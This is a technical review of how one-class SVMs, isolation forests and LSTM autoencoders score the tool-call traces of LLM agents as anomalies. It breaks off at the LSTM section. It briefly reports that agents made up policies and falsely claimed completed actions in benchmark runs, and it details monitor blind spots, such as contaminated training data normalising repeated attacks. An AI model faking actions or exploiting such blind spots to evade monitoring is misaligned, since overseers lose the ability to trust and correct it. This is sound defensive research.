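# LSTM autoencoders, one-class SVMs and isolation forests as detectors of abnormal agent behaviour

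## Agent behaviour as data for anomaly detection

Anomaly detection finds cases that do not fit the rest of the data. An anomaly detector learns from examples what normal cases look like, then gives each new case an anomaly score, which is higher the less normal the case looks. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert. Security researchers have run such detectors on the logs of computer users since the 1980s. More recently, they have tried them on agents built from large language models, which carry out tasks by calling tools to do things like search a database, open a file or send a message.

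Three detectors are common baselines in this work. A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around the normal examples. An isolation forest cuts the data at random places and counts the cuts needed to separate one case from all the others. The fewer cuts this takes, the more abnormal the case. An LSTM autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sequence and then rebuilds it; its score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy. All three need numbers as input, so someone has to choose how to convert an agent's behaviour into numbers, and the detectors can't find anything that the conversion leaves out.

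The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature detection, in which an engineer decides in advance what behaviour is undesirable and searches the logs for it. Axelsson (2000) compares the two approaches in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Signatures catch known violations quickly but tend to miss new ones. Anomaly detection can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described, or an insider who abuses legitimate privileges. However, it treats everything unusual as suspect, and a patient attacker may teach the detector that the attacker's activity is ordinary.

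### What a trace records

An agent, in the broad sense that this literature needs, is whatever acts step by step in an environment: a program, a vehicle, a person at a computer, a language model that calls tools. One run from start to finish is a session, and the recorded sequence of states, actions and results in that session is its trace. For agents that call tools, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write the trace as

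τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), with sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

where aₜ is the name of the tool at step t, uₜ the arguments that the agent passed to it, and oₜ the result that came back.

Some researchers add the agent's written reasoning to the data. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a thought, an action and an observation. Operators often cannot access the thought, so *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) collects traces at the gateway between the agent and its tools, where the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls are visible but not the prompts or the reasoning.

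A real log may lack even the arguments and results of tool calls. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens inside distributed software, recommends recording token counts. It makes message content, including tool calls and their results, opt-in and warns that this content probably contains personal data. The standard has fields for a tool call's arguments, identifier and result, so it can record the full step, but a team that never turns on content recording will have something closer to counts, error codes and timings.

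A complete log of tool calls records every tool and parameter, but not whether the agent's message to the customer matched what the tools returned or whether an action followed the company's policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such logs "structurally complete but semantically lossy". An auditor can only find mismatched messages and policy violations by comparing steps with one another and with a policy document.

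### A support agent and its odd sessions

An invented example makes the choices concrete. A support agent answers customers' questions with three tools: search looks up the customer's case, read opens a document, and reply sends the answer. Its normal sessions take one of two forms:

- search, read, reply
- search, read, read, reply

Three other sessions are abnormal:

- a loop: search, seven reads, reply
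- a wrong order: reply, read, search
- a wrong content: search, read, reply, in the usual order, but the reply goes to another customer

Published taxonomies cover all of these, but under conflicting names. In TraceAegis, a normal trace must both follow the order of earlier traces and make sense from step to step. For example, a clinic's triage agent normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then names a department. Naming the department first breaks the order condition, while sending a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat breaks the second condition even if the steps are in the usual order. TrajAD classifies loops as "process inefficiency". In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) separates contextual anomalies, which are steps that make sense alone but not for the task, from structural ones. A file deletion with a risky path counts as structural there,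 whereas in TraceAegis "structural" refers to the order of calls. Two papers that both report results on "structural" anomalies may therefore have tested different things.

### Three ways to turn a session into numbers

The table shows the five support sessions in three formats. The letters s, r and p stand for the vectors of a search, a read and a reply, and p′ for the vector of the reply to the wrong customer. For simplicity, all reads share one vector.

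| Session | Counts (search, read, reply) | Mean of the step vectors | Three-step windows not found in normal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, reply | (1, 1, 1) | (s + r + p) / 3 | none |
| search, read, read, reply | (1, 2, 1) | (s + 2r + p) / 4 | none |
| loop | (1, 7, 1) | (s + 7r + p) / 9 | read, read, read |
| wrong order | (1, 1, 1) | (s + r + p) / 3 | reply, read, search |
| wrong content | (1, 1, 1) | (s + r + p′) / 3 | none, if steps hold only tool names |

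Counts require the least computation of any format, and they reveal the loop immediately. But they discard order and content, so the other two abnormal sessions have exactly the same vector as the most common normal session, and no amount of tuning will let a detector tell them apart.

Researchers usually add lengths and times to the counts. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reduces each trace to 16 features covering tokens, latency, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and the model. In one of their input sets, Abbasi and colleagues use ten features that don't identify individual tools, including trace length, tool variety, the share of calls that write something and the length of the longest result.

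Another weakness of a count per tool is that it needs a fixed list of tools. If the company adds a refund tool after training, the old vector has no slot for it, and a session made up entirely of new tools becomes a row of zeros. Abbasi and colleagues track this with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also occurs in training. A test session of search, read, refund, reply has a coverage of three quarters.

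A researcher can include content by turning the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. Pooling then combines the step vectors into one vector per session, usually by taking the mean or maximum of each coordinate. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) embeds the arguments and the response of every call separately, at 384 numbers each, and joins their means and maximums over all calls into one vector of 1,536 numbers. It embeds only the first 512 characters of each input.

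Using content can improve detection substantially. Zavrak measures this by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, where 0.5 is chance. On sessions with tampered tool calls, a neural network trained on labelled attacks reached 0.640 from metadata alone (tool name, a hash of the arguments, response length) and 0.917 from content embeddings. The attacks in that dataset mostly changed arguments and responses rather than the choice of tools. Metadata would presumably have performed much better on a dataset full of loops.

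Like counting, pooling discards order entirely, because a mean or a maximum stays the same when the steps are reordered. In a real log the texts would differ a little, since an agent that replies before it reads has less to say. Averaging also dilutes the wrong reply, which makes up a third of the mean in a three-step session but a thirtieth in a thirty-step session. Advani blames this effect for the poor results of one-class SVMs and isolation forests on averaged step embeddings. Maximum pooling avoids the dilution but loses repetition, because seven identical reads have the same maximum as one.

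Another option is to pool scores instead of vectors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score each step separately and give the session the score of its least normal step. This prevents many normal steps from masking one abnormal step, although in their comparison the maximum was not the best rule on most of their datasets.

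An ordered window, the natural input for an LSTM autoencoder, keeps consecutive step vectors in sequence and slides along the trace one step at a time. The wrong order is now detectable because no normal session contains reply, read, search. Detecting the loop requires windows of at least three steps, since its two-step windows (search–read, read–read and read–reply) all occur in the normal session with two reads. With three steps, the abnormal window read, read, read appears five times. The window excludes everything outside it, including the total length of the session, but longer windows need far more data. An agent with 100 tools has 10,000 possible pairs of calls and a million possible triples, most of which will never occur in training even when they are harmless.

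Wrong content is hard to detect in every format. A sequence of tool names cannot show it. Step vectors that include the arguments do change, but the other customer's address is also an ordinary address. To find the error, a detector has to relate the customer in the search to the customer in the reply. Zavrak's results are consistent with this. Recall, the share of true anomalies that a detector flags, was 0.869 for attacks that altered both arguments and responses and 0.368 for attacks that altered arguments only. The lower figure comes from only 57 sessions in a single run, so its exact value is uncertain, but a plausible explanation is that one substituted file path or identifier moves the embedding no further than normal variation does.

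### What the training data must contain

Detectors also differ in the labels they need. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, a benchmark of anomalies in teams of language-model agents, compare four settings:

- Unsupervised training uses unlabelled data and relies on anomalies being few or far from the rest.
- Normal-only training, or one-class classification, fits the detector on examples that someone believes to be normal.
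- Partly labelled training adds a small number of known anomalies, 5% of them in MAADBench.
- Fully supervised training gives the detector a label for every example.

The meaning of "semi-supervised" varies between papers. Ma and colleagues use it for training with 5% of the anomalies labelled, while Pathak and colleagues use it for training on normal data only.

Normal-only training is the usual setting for the one-class SVM and the autoencoder. Someone still has to confirm that the training examples are normal, so the method is not quite label-free, as it is often described. Naagarajan and Streif fit both their reference and their threshold on successful runs, which they assume an operator can recognise from what happened afterwards. In their main corpus, 64 of 660 runs qualified. Mistakes in choosing normal examples leave anomalies in the training data, and the share of these anomalies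 is called contamination. A handful of misdirected replies among the support agent's "normal" sessions may be enough to make the detector treat the next one as normal.

Full supervision avoids that problem but can leave a detector untested on unfamiliar kinds of error. For TrajAD, the researchers built 31,742 anomalous traces by injecting errors into good ones, then paired each with its original. A detector trained on such data has seen every kind of error its builders thought of, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds.

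Dividing the data into training and test sets requires care in all four settings. Sessions on the same task tend to use the same tools, so a detector trained with labels can score well by recognising the task. A task-disjoint split prevents this by putting all sessions from a task in the same set.

### Abnormal, failed and harmful

An anomaly score measures how unusual a session is, so it can be high for a harmless session and low for a bad one.

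Bad behaviour can be common. Cao and colleagues examined three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a hidden violation, such as a made-up policy or a false claim to have done something. GPT-5 judged most of these violations and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. But even at 27%, violations are far too common to detect by their rarity, and a detector fitted on those "successes" would learn to treat them as normal.

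Failed runs can also look ordinary. Naagarajan and Streif, also working with τ-bench, found that most failures were omissions, in which the agent stops early, raises no error and politely hands the customer to a human. Successful runs can end with the same hand-off. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained an action that demonstrably made the goal unreachable.

Conversely, many abnormal steps do no lasting damage. In MAADBench, agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room, and 7.7% to 30.4% of their failed actions, depending on the language model, occurred in puzzles they eventually solved. The loops and detours in TrajAD also end with the task complete. They may be worth flagging because they waste money and time, but a benchmark that labels only failed tasks as abnormal would count those flags as errors.

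Some unusual sessions are benign. If a customer's question involves seven contracts, the support agent should read seven documents, and its counts will be (1, 7, 1), the same as the loop's. A normal session that resembles an abnormal one is called a hard negative, and a test set without hard negatives overstates the performance of every detector. AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues use, contains 1,500 hard negatives and 4,000 plainer benign traces.

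Whether a trace counts as anomalous therefore depends largely on who labelled it. Pathak and colleagues label a trace as a cycle, and hence as anomalous, if any agent or tool runs more than once. Under that rule, the support agent's second normal session would be an anomaly because it contains two reads.

### Alerts, errors and the base rate

Prevalence, written π, is the share of sessions or steps that are truly anomalous. Recall, also called the true-positive rate or TPR, is the share of those that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of normal cases that it flags by mistake. An analyst who has to work through the alerts cares most about precision, the share of alerts that are true anomalies, and precision follows from the other three:

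precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are anomalous and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are normal and flagged.

A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 produces mostly false alerts when 1% of sessions are anomalous. Among 10,000 sessions, 100 are anomalous and the detector catches 80 of them. It also raises alerts on 495 of the 9,900 normal sessions, so its precision is 80 / 575, or 0.14, with about six false alerts for every true one. On a test set that is half anomalies, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 0.94. In the 10,000 sessions, catching all 100 anomalies would raise precision only to 0.17. To make half the alerts true at a recall of 0.80, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008.

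Axelsson applied the base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 2000. He imagined a site with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which touches ten records. The prevalence is then 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, a detector needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson also cited studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its signals are false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

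Axelsson's arithmetic still holds, although his frequencies were guesses, as he acknowledged, and the detectors he reviewed are long obsolete. Tests on hijacked language-model agents have since produced the same collapse in precision at low attack rates. The unit being counted differs between settings, however. Axelsson counted audit records in groups of ten, while an agent monitor may count steps or whole sessions, and the error rate per step differs from the rate per session. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal steps, and the errors are independent, a normal session of twenty steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alert.

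Precision, recall, the false-positive rate and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are all calculated at a single threshold. F1, like precision, depends on prevalence. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers mostly report the AUROC or average precision. The AUROC is based on comparing pairs of one anomaly and one normal case, so it does not depend on how rare anomalies are, and a high value does not guarantee good alerts. Average precision is the mean of the precision at all thresholds, weighted by the recall gained at each. It depends on prevalence, so a detector that scores at random gets about 0.5 on a balanced test set and about 0.01 when 1% of cases are anomalous. Average precisions from test sets with different shares of anomalies are therefore not directly comparable. To correct for this, Abbasi and colleagues apply the formula above at every threshold,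 using a chosen prevalence, such as 1% or 2%, instead of the test set's own.

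## How one-class SVMs and isolation forests score a session

A one-class SVM and an isolation forest each take a single vector, such as a row of tool counts, and return an anomaly score.

### The one-class SVM

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) introduced the one-class SVM in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted a small region that contains most of the training data, without having to estimate how dense the data are at every point. Their method uses a function Φ to map each training vector xᵢ into a larger space, then looks for the flat surface (hyperplane) that separates as many of the mapped points as possible from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. With n training examples, the problem is to

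minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

where w is the direction of the hyperplane, ρ its offset, and ξᵢ the amount by which example i falls on the wrong side. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the price of leaving examples out.

Nobody has to compute Φ. The solution only needs the kernel k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y), which acts as a measure of similarity between two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster. The decision function is

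f(x) = sign(Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ)

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). Most are usually zero, and the training examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors. A new session counts as normal if its weighted similarity to the training examples is at least ρ. Its anomaly score is ρ minus that similarity, so sessions with positive scores lie outside the boundary.

The parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of training sessions outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that become support vectors. At ν = 0.05, both bounds are 5%. The share outside can be much lower than ν, so ν is not a forecast of the alert rate.

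*Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) presents nearly the same detector, but fits the smallest ball around the mapped data instead of the farthest hyperplane. It minimises R² + C Σ ξᵢ, where R is the radius and each point's squared distance from the centre is at most R² + ξᵢ. With a Gaussian kernel, every mapped point has length 1, so the data lie on the surface of a sphere. The ball and the hyperplane then cut off the same cap of that sphere, and the two methods give the same boundary when C = 1/(νn). With other kernels they can differ. Tax and Duin also showed how to use a few known anomalies by requiring the ball to exclude them.

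Schölkopf and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits from US mail, scanned at 16 by 16 pixels. They trained it only on zeros, with γ = 1/128, then gave it unseen zeros and other digits. At ν = 0.5, it accepted 44% of the new zeros and none of the other digits. At ν = 0.05, it accepted 91% of the zeros and 7% of the others. The training results satisfied the bounds set by ν. At ν = 0.05, 4% of the training zeros lay outside the boundary and 6% were support vectors.

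If the other digits are the anomalies, the second setting has a recall of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 0.09. That was a good result for a detector trained only on zeros. But if only 1% of incoming images were other digits, about nine alerts in ten would be false.

A second experiment was closer to searching an unlabelled log. The researchers took 2,007 images of the digits 0 to 9, added each image's label to its vector, and ranked the images by abnormality. Most of the 20 most abnormal images were odd-looking or mislabelled. At ν = 0.05, only 1.4% of the images fell outside the boundary, while 10.6% were support vectors.

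### Kernel width, feature scales and cost

The support agent example shows how much the kernel width matters. Suppose the training data are 256 normal sessions, 200 with one read and 56 with two. Each session's vector holds its counts of searches, reads and replies. At ν = 0.05, the solution splits the total weight equally between the two patterns, even though one is more than three times as common. Both patterns lie on the boundary and score 0. The next table gives the scores of a harmless session with three reads and of the loop, which has seven.

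| γ | Three reads | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a very narrow kernel (γ = 10), all sessions unlike the training examples get the same anomaly score, so the detector can't rank a loop above a slightly long session. The wide kernel ranks them sensibly, but on richer data, a kernel that is too wide also treats the gaps between separate groups of normal sessions as normal and misses anomalies that fall there. Normal-only data contain no anomalies to tune γ against, so people often set it from the median distance between training examples, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

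All three settings also give the harmless session with three reads a positive score, because the training data had no such session. More varied training data or a higher threshold would fix this.

Distances also depend on units. If the vector includes the length of the reply in characters, two ordinary replies of 400 and 900 characters differ by 250,000 in squared distance, while the loop differs from a normal session with two reads by only 25. Without rescaling, the number of reads would hardly affect the detector's score. Engineers usually divide each feature by its standard deviation in training. A feature that never varies in training, such as the number of searches, has a standard deviation of zero, so someone has to choose its scale by hand.

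One-class SVMs are slow on large logs. Comparing all pairs of 100,000 sessions takes ten billion kernel values. Solvers avoid storing them all, but training time still tends to grow between the square and the cube of the number of sessions. Scoring also slows down because each new session must be compared with every support vector, and training on 100,000 sessions at ν = 0.05 produces at least 5,000 support vectors. Larger values of ν make both training and scoring slower.

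### The isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, started from the observation that anomalies are few and different, so random cuts should separate them from the other data early. Their algorithm needs no distances and no kernel. Hîji, in *Anomaly Detection*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard settings, which the following steps use:

1. Draw a random subsample of 256 training cases.
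2. Pick a feature at random, then a cut value at random between that feature's minimum and maximum in the subsample. Cases below the cut go down one branch and the rest go down the other.
3. Keep cutting each branch until it holds a single case or only identical cases, or until the tree is 8 cuts deep.
4. Build 100 such trees, each from a new subsample.

The forest scores a session by running it down every tree and counting the cuts along each path, which gives the path length h(x). If the session ends in a leaf with m training cases, the algorithm adds c(m), an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. In an example from the original paper, isolating a point inside a cluster took 12 cuts and isolating an outlying point took 4.

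Path lengths grow with the size of the subsample, so the algorithm divides the mean path length by what it would expect from n cases:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(i) ≈ ln(i) + 0.5772

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

The score approaches 1 for a very short mean path and equals 0.5 when the mean path is c(n). For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.24, so a mean path of 4 gives a score of 2^(−4/10.24), or about 0.76.

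An isolation forest needs little compute because its trees are small and their size doesn't depend on the length of the log. A hundred trees use at most 25,600 training cases in total, and scoring a session takes at most 800 comparisons. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect the scores, since the cut values scale with the feature. Cortes's *An Introduction to Isolation Forests* lists this insensitivity to units among the forest's advantages over one-class SVMs, along with speed and robustness to outliers in the training data.

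### The original experiments on rare classes

Liu, Ting and Zhou tested the isolation forest on a dozen datasets, most of them classification datasets whose rare classes were treated as anomalies. They fitted the forest to all the data, including the anomalies, and used the labels only for evaluation. They compared it mainly with ORCA, which scores each case by its distance to its nearest neighbours. The table gives the AUROC on eight of the datasets.

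| Dataset | Cases | Anomalies | Isolation forest | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Http (network connections) | 567,497 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| ForestCover (land cover) | 286,048 | 0.9% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Smtp (network connections) | 95,156 | 0.03% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 2% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Annthyroid (thyroid disease) | 6,832 | 7% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Satellite (soil images) | 6,435 | 32% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
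| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 35% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar returns) | 351 | 36% | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The isolation forest did best on the large datasets with few anomalies, and did worse than ORCA on two small ones in which more than a third of the cases were labelled as anomalies. It was also far faster, taking about 16 seconds on the Http dataset, while ORCA took more than two and a half hours.

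A detector with a high AUROC on a rare class can still produce poor alerts. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) also reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the standard forest on Mammography, but the area under its precision–recall curve (nearly the same as average precision) was only 0.42.

In a longer 2012 paper, Liu, Ting and Zhou reported that the forest also had a higher AUROC than a one-class SVM. Cortes likewise argues that one-class SVMs are poorly suited to the Satellite data and that tuning would not close the gap. But his code fits the SVM at ν = 0.5 to all of the Satellite data, about a third of which are anomalies. This test favours the forest because the SVM has to draw its boundary around normal and abnormal cases together. The ranking may not hold for an operator who has a clean set of normal sessions to train on.

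### Why the loop may not stand out

For one-dimensional data, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected number of cuts. If the values in order are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the expected depth of xᵢ is

Σⱼ₌₂..ᵢ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁..ₙ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Normal support sessions differ only in their number of reads, so the formula applies to them. Suppose a subsample holds 200 sessions with one read, 55 with two and one looping session with seven. The first cut falls between 1 and 7. With probability 5/6 it lands above 2 and isolates the looping session; otherwise the second cut does. The expected depth is 1 + 1/6, or 1.17, which gives a score of 0.92. The normal sessions take about two cuts to separate, plus the correction for the many identical sessions in their leaves. Those with one read score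 0.46 and those with two score 0.54.

When the forest is trained only on normal sessions, all cuts fall between 1 and 2 reads, because a tree only cuts within the range of its training data. A session with seven reads therefore follows the same path as a session with two and gets the same score.

| Session | Loop in the training data | Normal sessions only |
|---|---|---|
| One read | 0.46 | 0.48 |
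| Two reads | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Three reads | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Loop (seven reads) | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that, in one dimension, a value beyond the training range has the same expected depth as the most extreme training value. The forest therefore can't score a loop as more abnormal than the longest normal session it trained on. If one training session in 256 had five reads, both that session and the loop would have very short paths. An operator could then catch the loop only by also accepting alerts on sessions with five reads.

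This weakness often does little harm in larger datasets. When Liu, Ting and Zhou removed the anomalies from the training data, the AUROC fell only from 0.9997 to 0.9919 on Http and from 0.8817 to 0.8802 on ForestCover, and larger subsamples made up the loss. Real data have more features and more outlying points than the support agent's counts, and any of these can give an anomaly a short path. But a log from an agent with a rigid routine may be closer to the toy example, and then the simplest fix is to add a rule that flags any session with more reads than the training maximum.

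The one-class SVM has no such trouble with the loop, because similarity keeps falling as the number of reads grows.

### Masking and swamping

Anomalies in the training data help a forest as long as there are few of them. Many similar anomalies form a group that takes many cuts to break up, which is called masking. Swamping is the opposite error, in which normal cases get high scores because they lie close to anomalies.

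If 20 of the 256 sessions were identical loops, 200 were one-read sessions and 36 were two-read sessions, a loop's score would drop from 0.92 to about 0.65. Loops would still rank above the two-read sessions, which would score 0.57, but by a much smaller margin. Zheng and colleagues find the same tendency in their one-dimensional theory. The gap between a cluster of anomalies at the edge of the data and the normal cases has to grow with the square of the cluster's size for a forest to detect the whole cluster. Ten anomalies need a gap on the order of a hundred times as wide as one does.

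Small subsamples are the main way the forest avoids missing clustered anomalies. A subsample of 16 from the same log would contain only one or two of the loops, which are easy to isolate. In an example with clustered anomalies, Liu, Ting and Zhou raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.91 by drawing subsamples of 128 instead of using all 4,096 cases.

A one-class SVM can be more fragile than an isolation forest when its training data contains anomalies. With ν = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, one loop among the 256 training sessions lowers the loop's score from 0.80 to 0.66. Six identical loops, which make up 2.3% of the training data and less than half of ν, lower it to 0. The boundary then passes through the loop, and the detector accepts every later one. This happens because the SVM caps the weight of each training session, so a pattern that appears often enough can take on all the weight it needs to count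 as normal. With the same six loops in its subsample, an isolation forest would still give a loop a score above 0.75. This supports Cortes's claim about robustness, at least for a tight group of anomalies that lies far from the other sessions.

Isolation forests also struggle with anomalies in the middle of the data. Zheng and colleagues show that an anomaly between two groups of normal cases is the easiest point to isolate only if it has a wide gap on both sides, and that the required gap grows with the square root of the number of normal cases. Suppose a support agent's normal sessions have either two reads or twenty. A session with eleven reads is abnormal, but a forest may well rate it less anomalous than the shortest or longest normal sessions.

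### Axis-parallel cuts and irrelevant features

Each cut in a standard forest uses a single feature, so in two dimensions all cuts are horizontal or vertical. Hariri and colleagues show that this distorts the scores. They generated one group of points around (0, 10) and another around (10, 0). Cuts through the two groups cross at (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the forest gave the empty regions there low anomaly scores.

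An agent could easily produce data of this kind. Suppose some normal sessions have ten searches and no reads, and others have ten reads and no searches. A session with ten of each is strange, but each count is ordinary on its own, so a standard isolation forest tends to score the session as fairly normal.

The extended isolation forest replaces the standard forest's single-feature cuts with slanted ones. At each branch it draws a random direction n and a random point p within the range of the data, and sends a case x to the left if (x − p)·n ≤ 0. The standard forest is the special case where n has only one non-zero coordinate. Hariri and colleagues fitted both versions to 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. On the two groups, the extended version raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.999 and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.303 to 0.997.

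They designed that example to expose the flaw, and the gains on real data were smaller. The AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.778 on Satellite and from 0.850 to 0.913 on Ionosphere, but only from 0.859 to 0.862 on Mammography. The ForestCover figures are identical to those for one of the synthetic datasets, so they are probably a copying error. The researchers found no appreciable difference in computing time.

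However, slanted cuts mix features, so units matter again, and a feature with a very large range can dominate the cuts. Hariri and colleagues expect the standard forest to do better when almost all the variation lies along one feature. Hîji notes that with many features, a slanted cut is more likely to miss the data and leave one branch empty, which wastes a level of the tree. A later variant, the generalised isolation forest, avoids this by first projecting the data onto the random direction and then cutting within the range of the projections. None of these variants helps with the support agent's loop under normal-only training. All the training sessions lie on one line and the loop lies further along it, so every cut leaves the loop on the same side as the two-read sessions.

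Irrelevant features are a problem for every version of these detectors. The content vectors that Zavrak built from tool calls have 1,536 coordinates. If an anomaly showed up in just one of them, a path of eight random cuts would have about a 0.5% chance of using it, so in a forest of 100 trees, an average of about 0.5 trees would use it. Embeddings usually spread information over many coordinates, so the real chance is higher, but irrelevant coordinates still dilute the signal. In one-class SVMs, random differences in many irrelevant features make all distances look alike.

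Liu, Ting and Zhou tested this by adding 506 columns of random noise to the Mammography and Annthyroid datasets, which have six features each. Detection improved when they first used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a feature's tails are, to choose which features each tree could use. Detection was best when the number of chosen features was close to the original six. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) instead requires someone to know which features matter, and tilts the random cuts so that unusual values in those features isolate a case sooner.

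### What the contamination setting changes

Software for isolation forests usually takes a "contamination" value, the user's guess at the share of anomalies in the training data. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, this value only sets the offset that the library subtracts from the raw scores before deciding which cases are outliers. It doesn't affect the trees or the raw scores. Raising contamination from 0.01 to 0.10 therefore produces more alerts and changes precision, recall and F1, but leaves the ranking of the sessions, the AUROC and the average precision unchanged. Two papers may report different F1 scores for an isolation forest on the same data only because they used different contamination values.

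Scikit-learn's automatic setting places the threshold at a score of 0.5 in the original paper's notation. This would be a poor choice for the support agent, because normal sessions with two reads score 0.57 under normal-only training. The detector would raise an alert on all of these sessions, which make up about 22% of normal traffic. It is better to set the threshold on separate normal sessions, at a false-positive rate the analysts can handle.

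Unlike the isolation forest's contamination setting, the SVM's ν can change which of two sessions looks more abnormal, because it affects the weights as well as the offset. People often choose the two settings in the same way, but a researcher who compares the detectors by AUROC has to report ν and can ignore contamination.

### Adding order and content

The other two abnormal sessions, the wrong order and the misdirected reply, have the same counts as the most common normal session, so each detector gives all three the same score. That score is 0 from the SVM and 0.48 from the forest trained on normal sessions.

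The simplest way to represent the order of calls is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive calls. With n = 2, the support agent's normal sessions contain three pairs: search–read, read–read and read–reply. A session with one read becomes (1, 0, 1), and one with two reads becomes (1, 1, 1). The wrong-order session contains only reply–read and read–search. Neither pair occurs in the training data, so neither has a column, and the session becomes (0, 0, 0).

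A one-class SVM with γ = 0.5 gives this vector a score of 0.51, clearly outside the boundary. The isolation forest still fails when trained only on normal sessions. A tree, as Zheng and colleagues define it, only cuts features that vary, and search–read and read–reply are both 1 in every training session. The forest therefore cuts only on read–read, where the wrong-order session has the same value as a normal session with one read, so both score 0.48. An extra column for "pairs never found in training" wouldn't help, because it would be zero throughout the training data.

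A forest therefore needs features that describe call order and vary among normal sessions. One option is to estimate from the training log how probable each call is given the previous one, then use the session's lowest or average probability as a feature. This value will vary among normal sessions, and a wrong-order session will fall at or below the low end of their range. It will then score about the same as the least probable normal sessions, which may be enough. Another option is to fit the forest to an unlabelled log that contains a few wrong-order sessions, so that the pair counts vary.

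Ordered windows keep more detail. An engineer can join the three step vectors in each window into one and give the session the score of its most abnormal window. Both detectors accept these longer vectors, but joining three steps triples the number of features, which worsens the problem of irrelevant features. If an agent inserts one harmless call, every later step also moves to a different position in the vector. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel then measures a large distance between two sessions that a person would call nearly identical. Kernels designed for sequences can reduce this problem by comparing shared subsequences instead of positions.

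*Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) extends the isolation forest to measurements that change over time, such as tokens used per step or a vehicle's speed, by treating each whole curve as one data point. The curves must be numerical, so the method can't use a list of tool names until the names are converted into meaningful numbers.

The remaining option is to learn the features. A neural network can read the steps in order and compress them into one vector, which then goes to an SVM or a forest. This removes the need to choose n-grams by hand, but the detectors can only use the information in that vector. A network trained to compress normal sessions may discard the detail that makes a rare session abnormal.

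The order of actions alone does not reveal the misdirected reply. To catch it, an engineer could add a feature that records whether the customer in the reply matches the customer in the search. With that feature added to the counts, the SVM in the example would give a mismatch a score of about 0.32. A forest trained on normal sessions would again ignore the feature, because it never varies in those sessions. But an engineer who has thought of this check could write a simple rule that blocks mismatched replies, without using either detector.

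## How an LSTM autoencoder scores a sequence

An LSTM autoencoder reads a sequence one step at a time and learns from normal sequences how to summarise them. A one-class SVM or an isolation forest takes a fixed-length vector instead, so an engineer has to decide in advance how that vector will represent the order of the steps.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM's gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it at each step:

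hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

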